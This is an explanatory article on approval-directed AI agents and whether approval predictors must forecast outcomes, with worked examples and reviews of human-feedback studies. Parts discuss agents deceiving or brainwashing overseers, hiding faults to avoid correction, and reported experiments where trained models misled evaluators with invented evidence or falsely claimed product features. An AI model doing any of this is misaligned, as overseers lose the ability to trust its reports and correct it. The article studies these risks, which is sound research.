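# Why predicting an overseer's approval may require modeling action outcomes

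## What is an approval-directed agent?

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that predicts how an overseer would rate each action it could take, then takes the one with the highest predicted rating. The overseer is usually a person, but can be a group of people or another machine. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the design in a 2014 essay, *Approval directed agents*. He offered it as an alternative to the goal-directed agent, which chooses actions for their effect on some measure of how good a state of the world is.

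When Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, most thinking about AI safety assumed that machines would pursue goals. The problem was then to find acceptable goals, because a machine as capable as its makers might shape the future around whatever goals it had. Christiano suspected that this assumption had narrowed the field's attention too early. People need machines to behave safely and usefully, and it was at least an open question whether a machine must have goals for how the world should be in order to do that.

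### The two decision rules

Christiano's essay describes a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For every available action, Arthur estimates how good Hugh would rate it, on a scale from 0 to 1, if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think about it. Arthur then takes the action with the highest estimate. The ratings are hypothetical, and Hugh doesn't actually give any. The part of the agent that estimates them is the approval predictor.

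In symbols, let *s* stand for the current situation and *a* for an action the agent could take in it. Let App(*s*, *a*) be the rating the overseer would give. The agent rarely knows that rating for sure, so it works with the expected rating, E[App(*s*, *a*)], which is the average of the possible ratings, each weighted by its probability given the agent's evidence. The approval-directed rule is then:

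> choose the action *a* with the highest E[App(*s*, *a*)]

A goal-directed agent follows a different rule:

> choose the action *a* with the highest Σ P(*o* | *s*, *a*) × U(*o*), summing over all outcomes *o*

Here *o* is an outcome, a way the world could go after the action. U(*o*) is its utility, or how good it is by the agent's own measure. P(*o* | *s*, *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. To supply these probabilities, the second rule needs an outcome model, an internal representation of what would follow from each action. The first rule uses only actions and the ratings they would get.

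Because the first rule uses the expected rating, it can lead Arthur to take a dangerous risk. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and assumes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off the bridge has an expected rating of 0.01, so Arthur drives across.

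Christiano proposed two remedies and thought Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can judge the action by what Arthur knew, and give a high rating for crossing only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He can also make the ratings reflect how bad the possible outcomes are. Suppose he rates a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0, and a detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge is safe. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. The ratings now reflect how much worse a collapse is than a delay, although Arthur still ranks only actions.

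An approval-directed agent is limited by its overseer's judgment. In chess, Arthur makes the moves Hugh would think are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano put the quality of Arthur's decisions at the lower of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities, since an action has to look good to both. But because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh can have far more time than he would in practice, along with assistants, powerful computers and even hindsight. He might also rate each choice about which line of play to explore next, instead of the final move. A system that makes billions of these small choices, each with careful thought behind it, could play much better than he does. Arthur can also advise Hugh, or oversee a more capable successor.

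### What Christiano claimed for the design

One claimed benefit is that the overseer needs to know less. A utility function for a very capable agent has to score whole futures. Christiano's follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, points out that judging a future well might mean evaluating billions of years of history in a world as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Judging an action is easier. Suppose an agent has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer can judge the choice without knowing where the diamond is, by working out which box is more likely to hold it given the agent's evidence and thinking time. People can do this kind of reflection, so their verdicts can serve as training data. This benefit comes from what the overseer evaluates, so it would remain even if the agent turned out to have goals of its own.

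The other benefits are more fragile. Christiano argued that approval-direction avoids locking in early design mistakes. A goal-directed agent built with the wrong goal, a bad theory of rational choice or poor starting assumptions may never correct the error, whereas an approval-directed agent would change its reasoning, and even its overseer, if its present overseer approved of the change. He also expected the design to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent will be listless, and somebody will soon notice. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem, because its makers would otherwise fix it.

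The follow-up essay added a third such benefit, corrigibility, which is a system's readiness to accept correction. If the overseer would rate shutting down above continuing to run, the agent shuts down, even when its own evidence suggests that it could serve its users better by continuing.

Each of these three arguments assumes that the agent has no goals of its own about outcomes. An agent with such a goal has a reason to keep its assumptions fixed, hide its faults and stay switched on, whatever its designers call its top-level rule. Christiano noted that Arthur might run an internal process that pursues a goal because doing so helps it predict what Hugh will rate highly. He listed whether a capable approval-directed agent can be built without internal goal-directed behavior as probably the most important question for further work.

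His tentative answer was to apply the rule to internal decisions as well. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of it, and below some level the machine would just follow its instructions, as any program does. In the follow-up he was less worried. Even if the internal parts worked toward the goal of a highly rated final action, he didn't see how a flaw in them would cause irreversible trouble while choosing a single action.

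If a designer trains an agent to obtain good evaluations from a person, the agent can succeed by deceiving or brainwashing that person. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, restates the case for approval-direction around this problem, drawing on a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski. An approval-directed agent consults the human's current judgment. It drops a plan to brainwash the human because the present human would rate the plan poorly, even though the brainwashed human would be pleased with it.

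Byrnes is sceptical of the training methods that Christiano went on to develop, but thinks this underlying idea may be worth keeping without them. He also repeats two difficulties that Demski raised. First, an agent may consider billions of plans, too many for a person to inspect, so it needs a learned substitute for the human, which may judge plans differently from the human. Second, an overseer who doesn't understand a plan can't usefully score it, which limits the agent where its abilities exceed the human's.

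### Learning to predict approval

The most direct way to build the substitute is supervised learning, which trains a program to reproduce labeled examples. The designer collects situations and actions, has the overseer rate them, and fits a function that takes *s* and *a* and returns an estimate of App(*s*, *a*). In 2014 Christiano treated learning from examples as the hardest case and was least comfortable with it. By the time of the follow-up, he preferred this approach. He warned, however, that the designer must then settle for the amount of reflection people can actually do, perhaps a week, and that a system could select actions whose descriptions alone distort the reader's judgment.

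People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a predictor from such comparisons. They worked with video games and simulated robots, and they used reinforcement learning, a method that trains an agent by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one they preferred. A neural network assigned a predicted reward to every step of a clip. If S₁ and S₂ are the totals for the two clips, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is:

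> exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

The formula gives a probability of 50 percent when the totals are equal, about 73 percent when one leads by one point, and about 88 percent when it leads by two. Training adjusts the network so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, works much like Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Christiano and colleagues used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. Across their tasks, people had to judge less than 1 percent of what the agent did.

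Much later work built on their predictor, but their agent was not approval-directed in the 2014 sense. The contractors judged clips of past behavior, so they saw a second or two of consequences along with the actions. The agent also learned to maximize the sum of its predicted rewards over time. Unlike Arthur, it could accept a low score now to reach higher ones later.

Developers now use learned predictors of this kind, called reward models, to train large language models. *C2* (2026) describes reward models as learned proxies for human preferences, and reports that those that return only a score respond to superficial features and do badly on material unlike their training data. In much of mathematics and coding, a program can check the answer directly, so there is no need to predict anyone's approval, but open-ended tasks have no such check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes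 the recent practice of splitting quality into a rubric of explicit criteria and having a language model judge each one. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) sets out to improve systems in which one component writes the rubric for a given instruction and another applies it. Large training runs now appear to mix several of these signals, according to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026).

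A reward model that scores a chatbot's replies is effectively an approval predictor, with each reply as the action. The main difference is that Arthur consults his predictor before every choice, while a chatbot's developers use the reward model during training and the finished chatbot usually replies without it.

### Who looks ahead

Arthur is a myopic agent: it takes the action with the best rating now and gives no weight to the ratings it will get later. In reinforcement learning, designers usually control how far ahead an agent looks with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Setting γ to 0 makes the agent myopic.

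An approval-directed agent can maximize its overseer's approval one step at a time because approval is supposed to reflect an action's long-term consequences. If it measured only immediate effects, the agent would behave foolishly. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal version, in which the overseer rates one action above another whenever they would prefer the agent to take it, taking long-term consequences into account. The theory assumes that the overseer knows the environment well enough for the highest-rated action to be the best one in the long run, which is a strong assumption.

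Two quantities from reinforcement learning help describe what such a rating might contain. The action-value, written Q(*s*, *a*), is the total future reward expected from taking action *a* in situation *s* and then following a given policy (a rule for choosing actions). The advantage of an action is its action-value minus the total future reward expected from following the policy in that situation. Suppose a delivery robot at a junction makes 6 further successful deliveries that day on average if it follows its policy, and 8 if it first turns left. Turning left then has an action-value of 8 and an advantage of 2. Within one situation, both quantities rank the actions in the same order because the advantage subtracts the same number from each action-value.

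In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) combine a myopic agent with approval of roughly this kind. The agent maximizes its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. They present the method as a formal version of a target similar to the one Christiano described in 2014. They expect the overseer to often predict the action's value directly, without watching what the agent does next. They also cite earlier research that models human feedback as an advantage.

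In all of these designs, the foresight comes from the overseer. Christiano's instruction to Hugh was to rate action *a* above action *b* whenever Hugh expects *a* to have better consequences. Arthur then has to predict a rating that Hugh based on what he thought would happen next. Can an approval predictor get such ratings right without its own model of outcomes? If it can't, does the agent still differ in any important way from one that pursues goals?

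## Why would predicting approval require forecasting outcomes?

If Hugh rates actions by the consequences he expects, his ratings have forecasts built into them, and a machine that predicts the ratings well would seem to need those forecasts too. The argument has four steps:

1. Overseers rate actions largely by the consequences they expect.
2. Ratings therefore change when those expectations change, even if the action stays the same.
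3. A predictor that is accurate across varied situations must track whatever the ratings vary with.
4. The predictor must therefore track the consequences that overseers expect.

Step 1 is an empirical claim about how people judge, and it could be false of some overseers, such as one who only checks whether an action follows the rules. Step 2 follows from step 1, except where two different expectations happen to earn the same rating. Step 3 is mostly logic, since a predictor whose estimates stay the same while the ratings change is inaccurate by definition. But the word "varied" adds a second empirical condition, that the agent meets situations in which the overseer's expectations differ enough to change the ratings. If steps 1 to 3 hold, step 4 follows.

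Suppose two situations look the same to the predictor, but the overseer would give an action a rating of *r*₁ in one and *r*₂ in the other. The predictor has to give the same estimate in both, so in at least one of them its error is at least |*r*₁ − *r*₂| / 2. More training examples won't reduce that error, because it comes from missing information about the current situation.

A predictor tracks an expectation, in the weak sense used here, if its estimates change when the expectation changes. It might do this by simulating the future or by responding to cues that usually accompany the expectation. This definition leaves open whether cues alone can be enough.

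### A full disk

Suppose an agent looks after a server whose disk is full. It can delete old backups, compress the logs, or ask somebody first. Deleting the backups is worth 10 if nobody ever needs them and −100 if somebody does. Compressing the logs is worth 6 and asking is worth 4, whatever happens later. If *p* is the overseer's estimate of the chance that somebody will need the backups, the overseer rates deletion at:

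> (1 − *p*) × 10 − *p* × 100 = 10 − 110*p*

This overseer puts the chance at 2 percent. Deletion therefore gets a rating of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, the highest of the three, so an approval-directed agent deletes the backups.

To make that choice, the agent only has to compare 7.8, 6 and 4. But the 7.8 for deleting old backups depends on how likely the overseer thinks it is that somebody will need them. Suppose the disk fills up again a few months later, just before a tax audit, and the overseer now puts that chance at 10 percent. The rating for deletion drops to −1, the lowest of the three, although the command is exactly the same. A smaller increase would also change the order, since deletion falls behind compression once *p* passes about 3.6 percent.

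The size of the possible loss matters as well as its probability. If the company keeps a second copy of the backups in another building, needing the deleted ones might score −5 instead of −100. Even with a 10 percent chance of needing them, deletion would rate 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 and rank first again.

Suppose a predictor has learned only the average rating for deletion. If the overseer's estimate is 2 percent in nine cases out of ten and 10 percent in the tenth, that average is 0.9 × 7.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 6.92. The predictor always returns 6.92, which is off by less than a point in nine cases out of ten. But because 6.92 is more than 6, the agent deletes the backups every time, including just before the audit.

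If the overseer's estimate were 2 percent every time, the predictor could memorize 7.8 and never forecast anything. That might be enough for a narrow, repetitive job. The argument applies when an agent keeps meeting new situations, which is where a capable assistant would be most useful.

A better predictor might read the calendar and learn that overseers dislike deletions before audits. The calendar helps only because an audit makes someone more likely to want the old files. Suppose the next warning is an email from a colleague who has found corrupted records in the main database, and the training data contains no such email. To predict that rating correctly, the predictor has to connect corrupted records with a need for backups, which is a connection between events in the world.

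### How the objection developed

The earliest version of the objection seems to be Christiano's own concession that Arthur might pursue goals internally to predict Hugh's ratings. Elsewhere in the 2014 essay, he argued that prediction shouldn't be too hard, because even a fairly weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that lead to Hugh getting candy. But to apply that rule to an action it hasn't seen before, Arthur has to predict an outcome, namely whether the action leads to candy.

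Christiano later used the term "act-based agents" for approval-directed agents and two related designs, one that does what the user would tell it to do and one that does what the user would prefer. In an essay on the website Arbital, he argued that such agents would be robust to errors, because a machine needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user wouldn't approve of being killed. He thought they would be robust partly because they were limited to the user's foresight. An agent may still need a good deal of foresight within that limit.

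In a comment under the essay, Christiano reported an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky expected a predictor of human behavior to learn a generalization such as "people approve of actions that maximize expected utility". The predictor's version of utility might differ from the human one, or its model of how choices lead to results might be wrong. It could then predict approval for an action that kills the users, because that action scores best by its learned standard.

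Christiano objected that such a prediction would be objectively bad, and would look comically bad to a person. He thought the crux was how hard it is for a machine to notice that a prediction like this is wrong, or at least uncertain. He disputes that disaster would follow, but not that a predictor might learn a rule about outcomes, so his answer doesn't rebut step 4 of the argument.

Ryan Carey replied that Christiano's point seemed right for actions that resemble the ones people normally take. But an agent that searches for the highest-scoring action may find an unusual one that scores well only because the predictor has misjudged it. In the disk example, a predictor might be nearly perfect on the commands that administrators use every week but badly wrong about the effects of an obscure command. The agent might then prefer the obscure command because of that error.

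Other sceptics went further. In one of several remarks collected on IssaRice's wiki page *User:IssaRice/AI safety/Possibility of act-based agents*, the writer maintains that any system able to predict a person in a room must be using some kind of consequentialist machinery, meaning machinery that selects actions for their expected results. It might, for example, model the person as a roughly rational planner. This claim is stronger than step 4. The four-step argument requires only that the predictor's estimates respond to expected consequences, by whatever means.

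IssaRice also lists Christiano's replies to the sceptics, as far as IssaRice understands them. One is to have overseers rate the agent's internal steps. Christiano also expects the overseer to be much more capable than the agent, and so better able to catch problems. And because the agent searches over single actions, each stage of a plan to deceive the overseer would have to win high approval separately. These replies concern how to keep the agent's foresight harmless. They don't remove the need for forecasts, since an overseer who judges an internal step well presumably does so partly by considering where it leads.

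### What human feedback contains

Researchers were already training programs to predict how people rate actions before Christiano wrote his essay. In the late 2000s, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed TAMER, a method for teaching an agent with live human feedback. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. A trainer watches the agent and gives numerical feedback as it acts. The agent learns to predict the feedback for each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. If the agent makes decisions very quickly, TAMER divides each piece of feedback among the last few actions. TAMER is close to a working version of Arthur, except that Arthur predicts what a person would say after hours of thought.

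TAMER doesn't plan ahead, so it relies on its trainers to do that. MacGlashan and colleagues note that one can read the trainers' feedback as examples of the action-value under the best policy.

Another sign that trainers consider future outcomes when giving feedback came from programs that treated the feedback as ordinary reward, to be added up over time. Earlier researchers had found that such programs often fall into loops. For instance, if a trainer praises every step toward a door, an agent can collect more praise by stepping back and approaching the door again. The trainer praised the step because it brought the agent closer to the door, but repeating this loop gets the agent no closer.

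MacGlashan and colleagues then tested whether people rate an action differently depending on how the agent has been behaving. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants were told that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw an example of its behavior. The bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise), where 0 meant doing nothing.

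Every dog made three trips. On the first two it behaved as advertised, and on the third it always took the alright route. The researchers compared ratings of the first step of that third trip, which was the same in every group:

| Dog's earlier behavior | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step from the same square therefore earned mild praise after bad behavior and punishment otherwise. A predictor given only the square and the step would give the same estimate for all three groups. By the half-the-gap rule, that estimate would differ from the mean rating of at least one group by 14 points or more.

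MacGlashan and colleagues explain the pattern with the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behavior. Suppose three actions have action-values of 2, 5 and 8. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 3 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −3. On this explanation, feedback depends on what the person giving it expects the action to lead to and on what they expect the agent would otherwise have achieved.

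The dog data fit this explanation only in part. An alright dog that keeps taking the alright route is doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage should be 0, yet its step had the lowest mean rating of the three, at −18.3. The alright and good groups didn't differ significantly, but the alright group's mean was still far from 0. Trainers might also have been rewarding visible improvement over the previous trip, which takes memory but not much foresight. The experiment clearly shows that people's ratings depend on more than the current action, but it is weaker evidence that they depend on a forecast.

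The explanation worked well as an engineering idea. MacGlashan and colleagues based a learning method called COACH on it, and used the method to teach five behaviors to a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. They also found a case in which TAMER could unlearn what it had been taught, because trainers give less praise as an agent improves, while TAMER is designed on the assumption that their feedback on an action stays the same.

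### Regret against summed reward

A sharper test sets two accounts of human preference against each other. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that people prefer the video clip with the larger sum of rewards inside it. In 2022, Knox and several colleagues proposed that people prefer the clip with less regret, which is how far the behavior in it falls short of the best the agent could have done. If nothing in the environment happens by chance, the regret of a clip is:

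> regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end))

V\* is the most reward the agent could still collect from a given situation if it acted perfectly. The V\*(end) term makes regret depend on events after the clip ends.

Suppose a robot is 5 steps from its goal and every step costs 1 point. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The summed reward is −2 for both clips. The best possible total from the start is −5. The first clip leaves the robot 3 steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second leaves it 7 steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Most people would prefer the first clip entirely because it leaves the robot fewer steps to take, and neither clip shows those steps.

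Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) summarize the 2022 findings in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Assuming that people choose based on regret, rather than summed reward, gave a higher probability to the choices they actually made. Programs that used this assumption also needed fewer human comparisons to learn a good reward function. In theory, regret-based choices contain enough information to identify the underlying reward function in cases where choices based on summed reward don't.

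The 2023 paper then shows that if people choose by regret but a reward model's designers assume they choose by summed reward, the model learns an approximation of the advantage, measured against the best possible policy. If the approximation were perfect, an agent could act optimally without planning, by taking the highest-scoring action in each situation. The score would already reflect each action's long-run consequences, much as the 7.8 reflects the chance of needing the backups.

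This may help explain why, in Christiano and colleagues' original video-clip experiments, agents trained on human judgments sometimes did better than agents trained on the task's true reward. They suggested that human feedback might be better shaped, meaning that it gives the agent more guidance along the way.

The best recent evidence comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants learned the rules and scoring of a small delivery game by playing it, then compared pairs of partial routes. In each experiment, a control group judged the routes without steering. The researchers steered other groups toward summed reward or regret by displaying the relevant number on screen, training people to calculate it, training them in one game and testing them in another, or rewording the question. The table gives the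 percentage of choices that each measure predicted correctly.

| How the researchers steered people | Summed reward, control group | Regret, control group | Summed reward, group steered to it | Regret, group steered to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | 48.6 | 55.9 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 | 68.8 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0 | 72.9 | 86.3 | 72.6 |
| Reworded question | 54.8 | 69.9 | 65.2 | 68.7 |

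Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did in all four control groups, by 7 to 15 percentage points. So people looked ahead without being told to, at least in a game they understood. This is good support for step 1. But regret failed to predict 27 to 44 percent of the control groups' choices, so expected consequences are only part of what influences people's judgments.

The steered groups show that training can change how much weight people give to the future. Participants trained to judge a route by its score so far could largely ignore what would happen next, but they had reservations about the rule. When asked how often they agreed that the better route was the one with the higher score so far, they gave an average of 4.2 out of 7, while those trained to compare the highest final score still within reach gave their own rule 6.3. Each of these groups had only ten people,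 but the gap is large. Even when the researchers worded the question to focus on immediate outcomes, later prospects seemed to affect the answers.

A designer could use this flexibility to make step 1 false by training overseers to rate only what has already happened. The predictor would then have much less to forecast, but the agent would lose the foresight it gets from the ratings.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested a version of the game that involved chance, where a vehicle that entered a tunnel came out of another at random and could land on a sheep, which ended the game with a heavy penalty. Regret depends on the expected outcome of entering the tunnel, while a closely related measure, the change in expected return, also depends on where the vehicle happened to come out. In the control group, regret predicted 65.9 percent of choices and the change in expected return predicted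 67.8 percent, too close to tell whether people were rating the gamble or the result. They had seen the result in the clips, whereas Arthur needs a rating for an action nobody has taken yet.

All of this evidence comes from small games with known rules. Most training of chatbots treats a whole reply as a single step, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the different accounts of preference then become largely equivalent. The experiments therefore can't show how far ahead people look when they rate a chatbot's advice, but they make it more plausible that people look ahead when an agent acts over many steps, such as when managing a server.

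### Expectations that turn out to be wrong

In the delivery game, the researchers had taught participants what would happen, so their expectations were mostly correct. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider what changes when people are mistaken. Their paper is mathematical and computational, and involves no human participants. They propose that people score a clip by its bootstrapped return:

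> sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)

Here V(end) is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come, which doesn't have to be right.

They give the example of someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. Clip A shows the robot taking one step to the left edge of a grid, and clip B shows a path twice as long. Each step scores −1, so A has the higher total, −1 against −2. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end may well prefer B, while someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer A. Both people want the same thing and have watched the same clips, so their preferences differ only because they expect different things to happen next.

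A learner that leaves out these beliefs can mistake a means for a goal. Marklund and Van Roy describe a person who compares stretches of chess games and often picks those in which the opponent loses their queen. The person cares only about winning and favors capturing the queen because it usually helps. A learner that assumes these choices reflect summed reward may conclude that capturing queens is good in itself. It would then predict approval for a capture that lets the opponent deliver checkmate, even if the person foresees the checkmate.

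Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain assumptions, a learner can recover what a person wants from their choices even when the person has false beliefs about the environment. The learner does this by learning the reward function separately from the person's estimate of the future, and it needs both to predict approval. Suppose the overseer thinks the grid wraps around, but it doesn't. The overseer will approve of the step to the left, so a predictor that correctly forecasts the dead end will get the rating wrong unless it also accounts for the overseer's belief.

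## Whose forecast must the predictor match?

Whether a predictor should reproduce its overseer's mistakes depends on which rating its designers want it to predict. Immediate approval is the rating the overseer would give on first seeing the proposed action, so the predictor has to model what the overseer believes now, including any errors. Reflective approval is the rating the overseer would give after long and well-informed thought, so the predictor has to predict what the overseer would then believe. Hindsight approval is the rating the overseer gives after seeing the action's results, so the predictor has to forecast those results. In every case, it must also model how much the overseer would mind each possible result.

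### One deletion, three ratings

In the earlier example of the server with the full disk, the overseer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that somebody will need the old backups. The agent has read the company calendar, knows a tax audit is coming, and correctly puts the chance at 10 percent.

The overseer's immediate rating for deletion is still 7.8, ahead of 6 for compressing the logs and 4 for asking first. An agent that predicts immediate approval perfectly therefore deletes the backups. But if we combine the overseer's scores with the agent's better probability estimate, deletion is worth only 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. The agent knows about the audit, but this doesn't change its choice because the overseer doesn't know about it.

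Suppose the overseer, after a few hours of reflection, would check the calendar and also arrive at 10 percent. The reflective rating for deletion is then −1, and an agent that predicts that rating compresses the logs.

In hindsight, the overseer would rate deletion 10 if nobody had needed the backups and −100 if somebody had. The agent has to choose before it knows whether anybody will need the backups, so it averages the two ratings using its own probabilities. The result is again −1, and the agent compresses the logs.

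| Rating the agent predicts | Estimate that decides it | Predicted rating for deletion | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The overseer's present estimate, 2% | 7.8 | Delete the backups |
| Reflective | The estimate the overseer would reach, 10% | −1 | Compress the logs |
| Hindsight | The agent's own estimate, 10% | −1 | Compress the logs |

Reflective and hindsight approval agree here only because the agent and the reflecting overseer reach the same estimate. Suppose the agent has seen a message showing that the accountant already has copies of the files, and lowers its estimate to 1 percent. If the overseer wouldn't find that message even after thinking for a week, the reflective rating for deleting the backups stays at −1, and an agent that predicts reflective approval still compresses the logs. The expected hindsight rating rises to 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so an agent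 that predicts hindsight approval deletes the backups.

The two targets coincide when the reflecting overseer would have all of the agent's evidence and use it at least as well. The overseer may discover things the agent doesn't know, but if the agent can't guess which way those discoveries would push the estimate, its prediction stays the same. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a similar condition. If the overseer's rating is an efficient estimate of an action's real value, meaning roughly that the agent can't predict which way the rating errs, then an agent that maximizes the rating also maximizes the real value as far as it can tell. According to the essay, this is hard to achieve even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

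### Convincing without being correct

Immediate approval is the easiest of the three to collect, and most human feedback is close to it. The danger is that an agent can earn it by appearing to be right when it is wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to measure the difference in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained two small language models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. For the questions, they tried one reward model built from people's evaluations of similar answers and another built from general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to build a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, people checking programs had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests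 each.

Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage or ten minutes to judge a program. The table compares their verdicts with the known right answers, in percentages.

| Task and reward | All outputs misjudged, before training | After | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, evaluations of similar answers | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
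| Passages, general preferences | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The trained models backed wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model got more answers right and misled people far less often.

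Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) cast doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a longer post under the same title, they concede that their tests are not comprehensive, but doubt that the original experiments show much about how strongly ordinary training rewards misleading people. The figures in the table are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, though the concern that prompted the experiment doesn't depend on it.

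Another experiment shows the gap between approval and outcomes more clearly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied AI shopping assistants in 1,200 simulated scenarios. The customer sees only each product's price and has to ask the assistant about everything else. The assistant has a table of the products' features, which is sometimes incomplete. The researchers focused on the cheapest product and the feature the customer wanted, since a customer is happiest to hear that the cheapest product has it.

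When its table showed that the product lacked the feature, the model Llama-3-8b claimed the product had it in 11.8 percent of cases before training on customer satisfaction and 67.9 percent after. When the table left the feature blank, the rate of this claim rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. More than 80 percent of the trained model's replies received the top satisfaction rating.

Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. They concluded that it had stopped committing itself to reporting the facts, more than it had become confused about them. Statements that were literally true but misleading also harmed customers' purchases almost twice as much as before. The assistants were small by current standards. Another language model classified their claims, but the increases are too large for occasional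 misclassification to explain.

A satisfied customer predicts that the product will do what they want. The trained assistant was good at leading customers to make that prediction, and it often had information showing that the prediction was wrong. In this respect it resembles the agent that knows about the audit and deletes the backups anyway.

### Waiting to see what happened

A customer who opens the box and finds the feature missing would probably want to change the rating. Liang and colleagues took both their shopping scenarios and their trained models from *RLHS*, a January 2025 paper that four of them co-wrote. *RLHS* proposes reducing the misalignment that comes from human feedback by having people judge after they see simulated consequences.

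With simulated hindsight, the forecast that matters is the simulator's. If the overseer of the server watches 100 simulated futures and somebody needs the backups in two of them, the average rating for deletion is 7.8. An agent trained on those ratings deletes the backups, just as it would under immediate approval. The 2 percent now comes from the simulator, so the simulator needs information about the audit. Real hindsight doesn't depend on a simulator's forecast, but the overseer has to wait for it, and some effects take years to appear.

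An easier approach is to ask people to think further ahead. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) describes a study in which raters compared replies to people who had asked for advice online. Before one of the rankings, the researchers asked the raters to imagine the person following the advice consistently over the next few months. This may lead raters to consider effects they would otherwise have ignored, but they still have to make the forecast themselves. An overseer who doesn't know about the audit could imagine several months in which nobody needs the backups.

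Hindsight also has a drawback, because people tend to judge a decision by how it happened to turn out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the quality of thinking behind various medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to perform a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8 percent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no, but as a group those seven had still given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

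*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Success raised the ratings by about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect in psychology. The effect was smaller in the original study, where the students saw both endings and many said they had repeated their earlier answer. In the replication, even people who said outcomes shouldn't count gave ratings 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success. An overseer who means to judge an agent only by what it knew may therefore fail to do so after learning the result.

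Baron and Hershey found that the result of an option nobody chose can also affect how people rate a decision. In another experiment, a man could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated his decision 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Similarly, an overseer who learns that nobody needed the backups might mark the agent down for sensibly choosing to compress the logs. To predict that rating, the agent has to forecast both what will happen and how unfairly the overseer will react.

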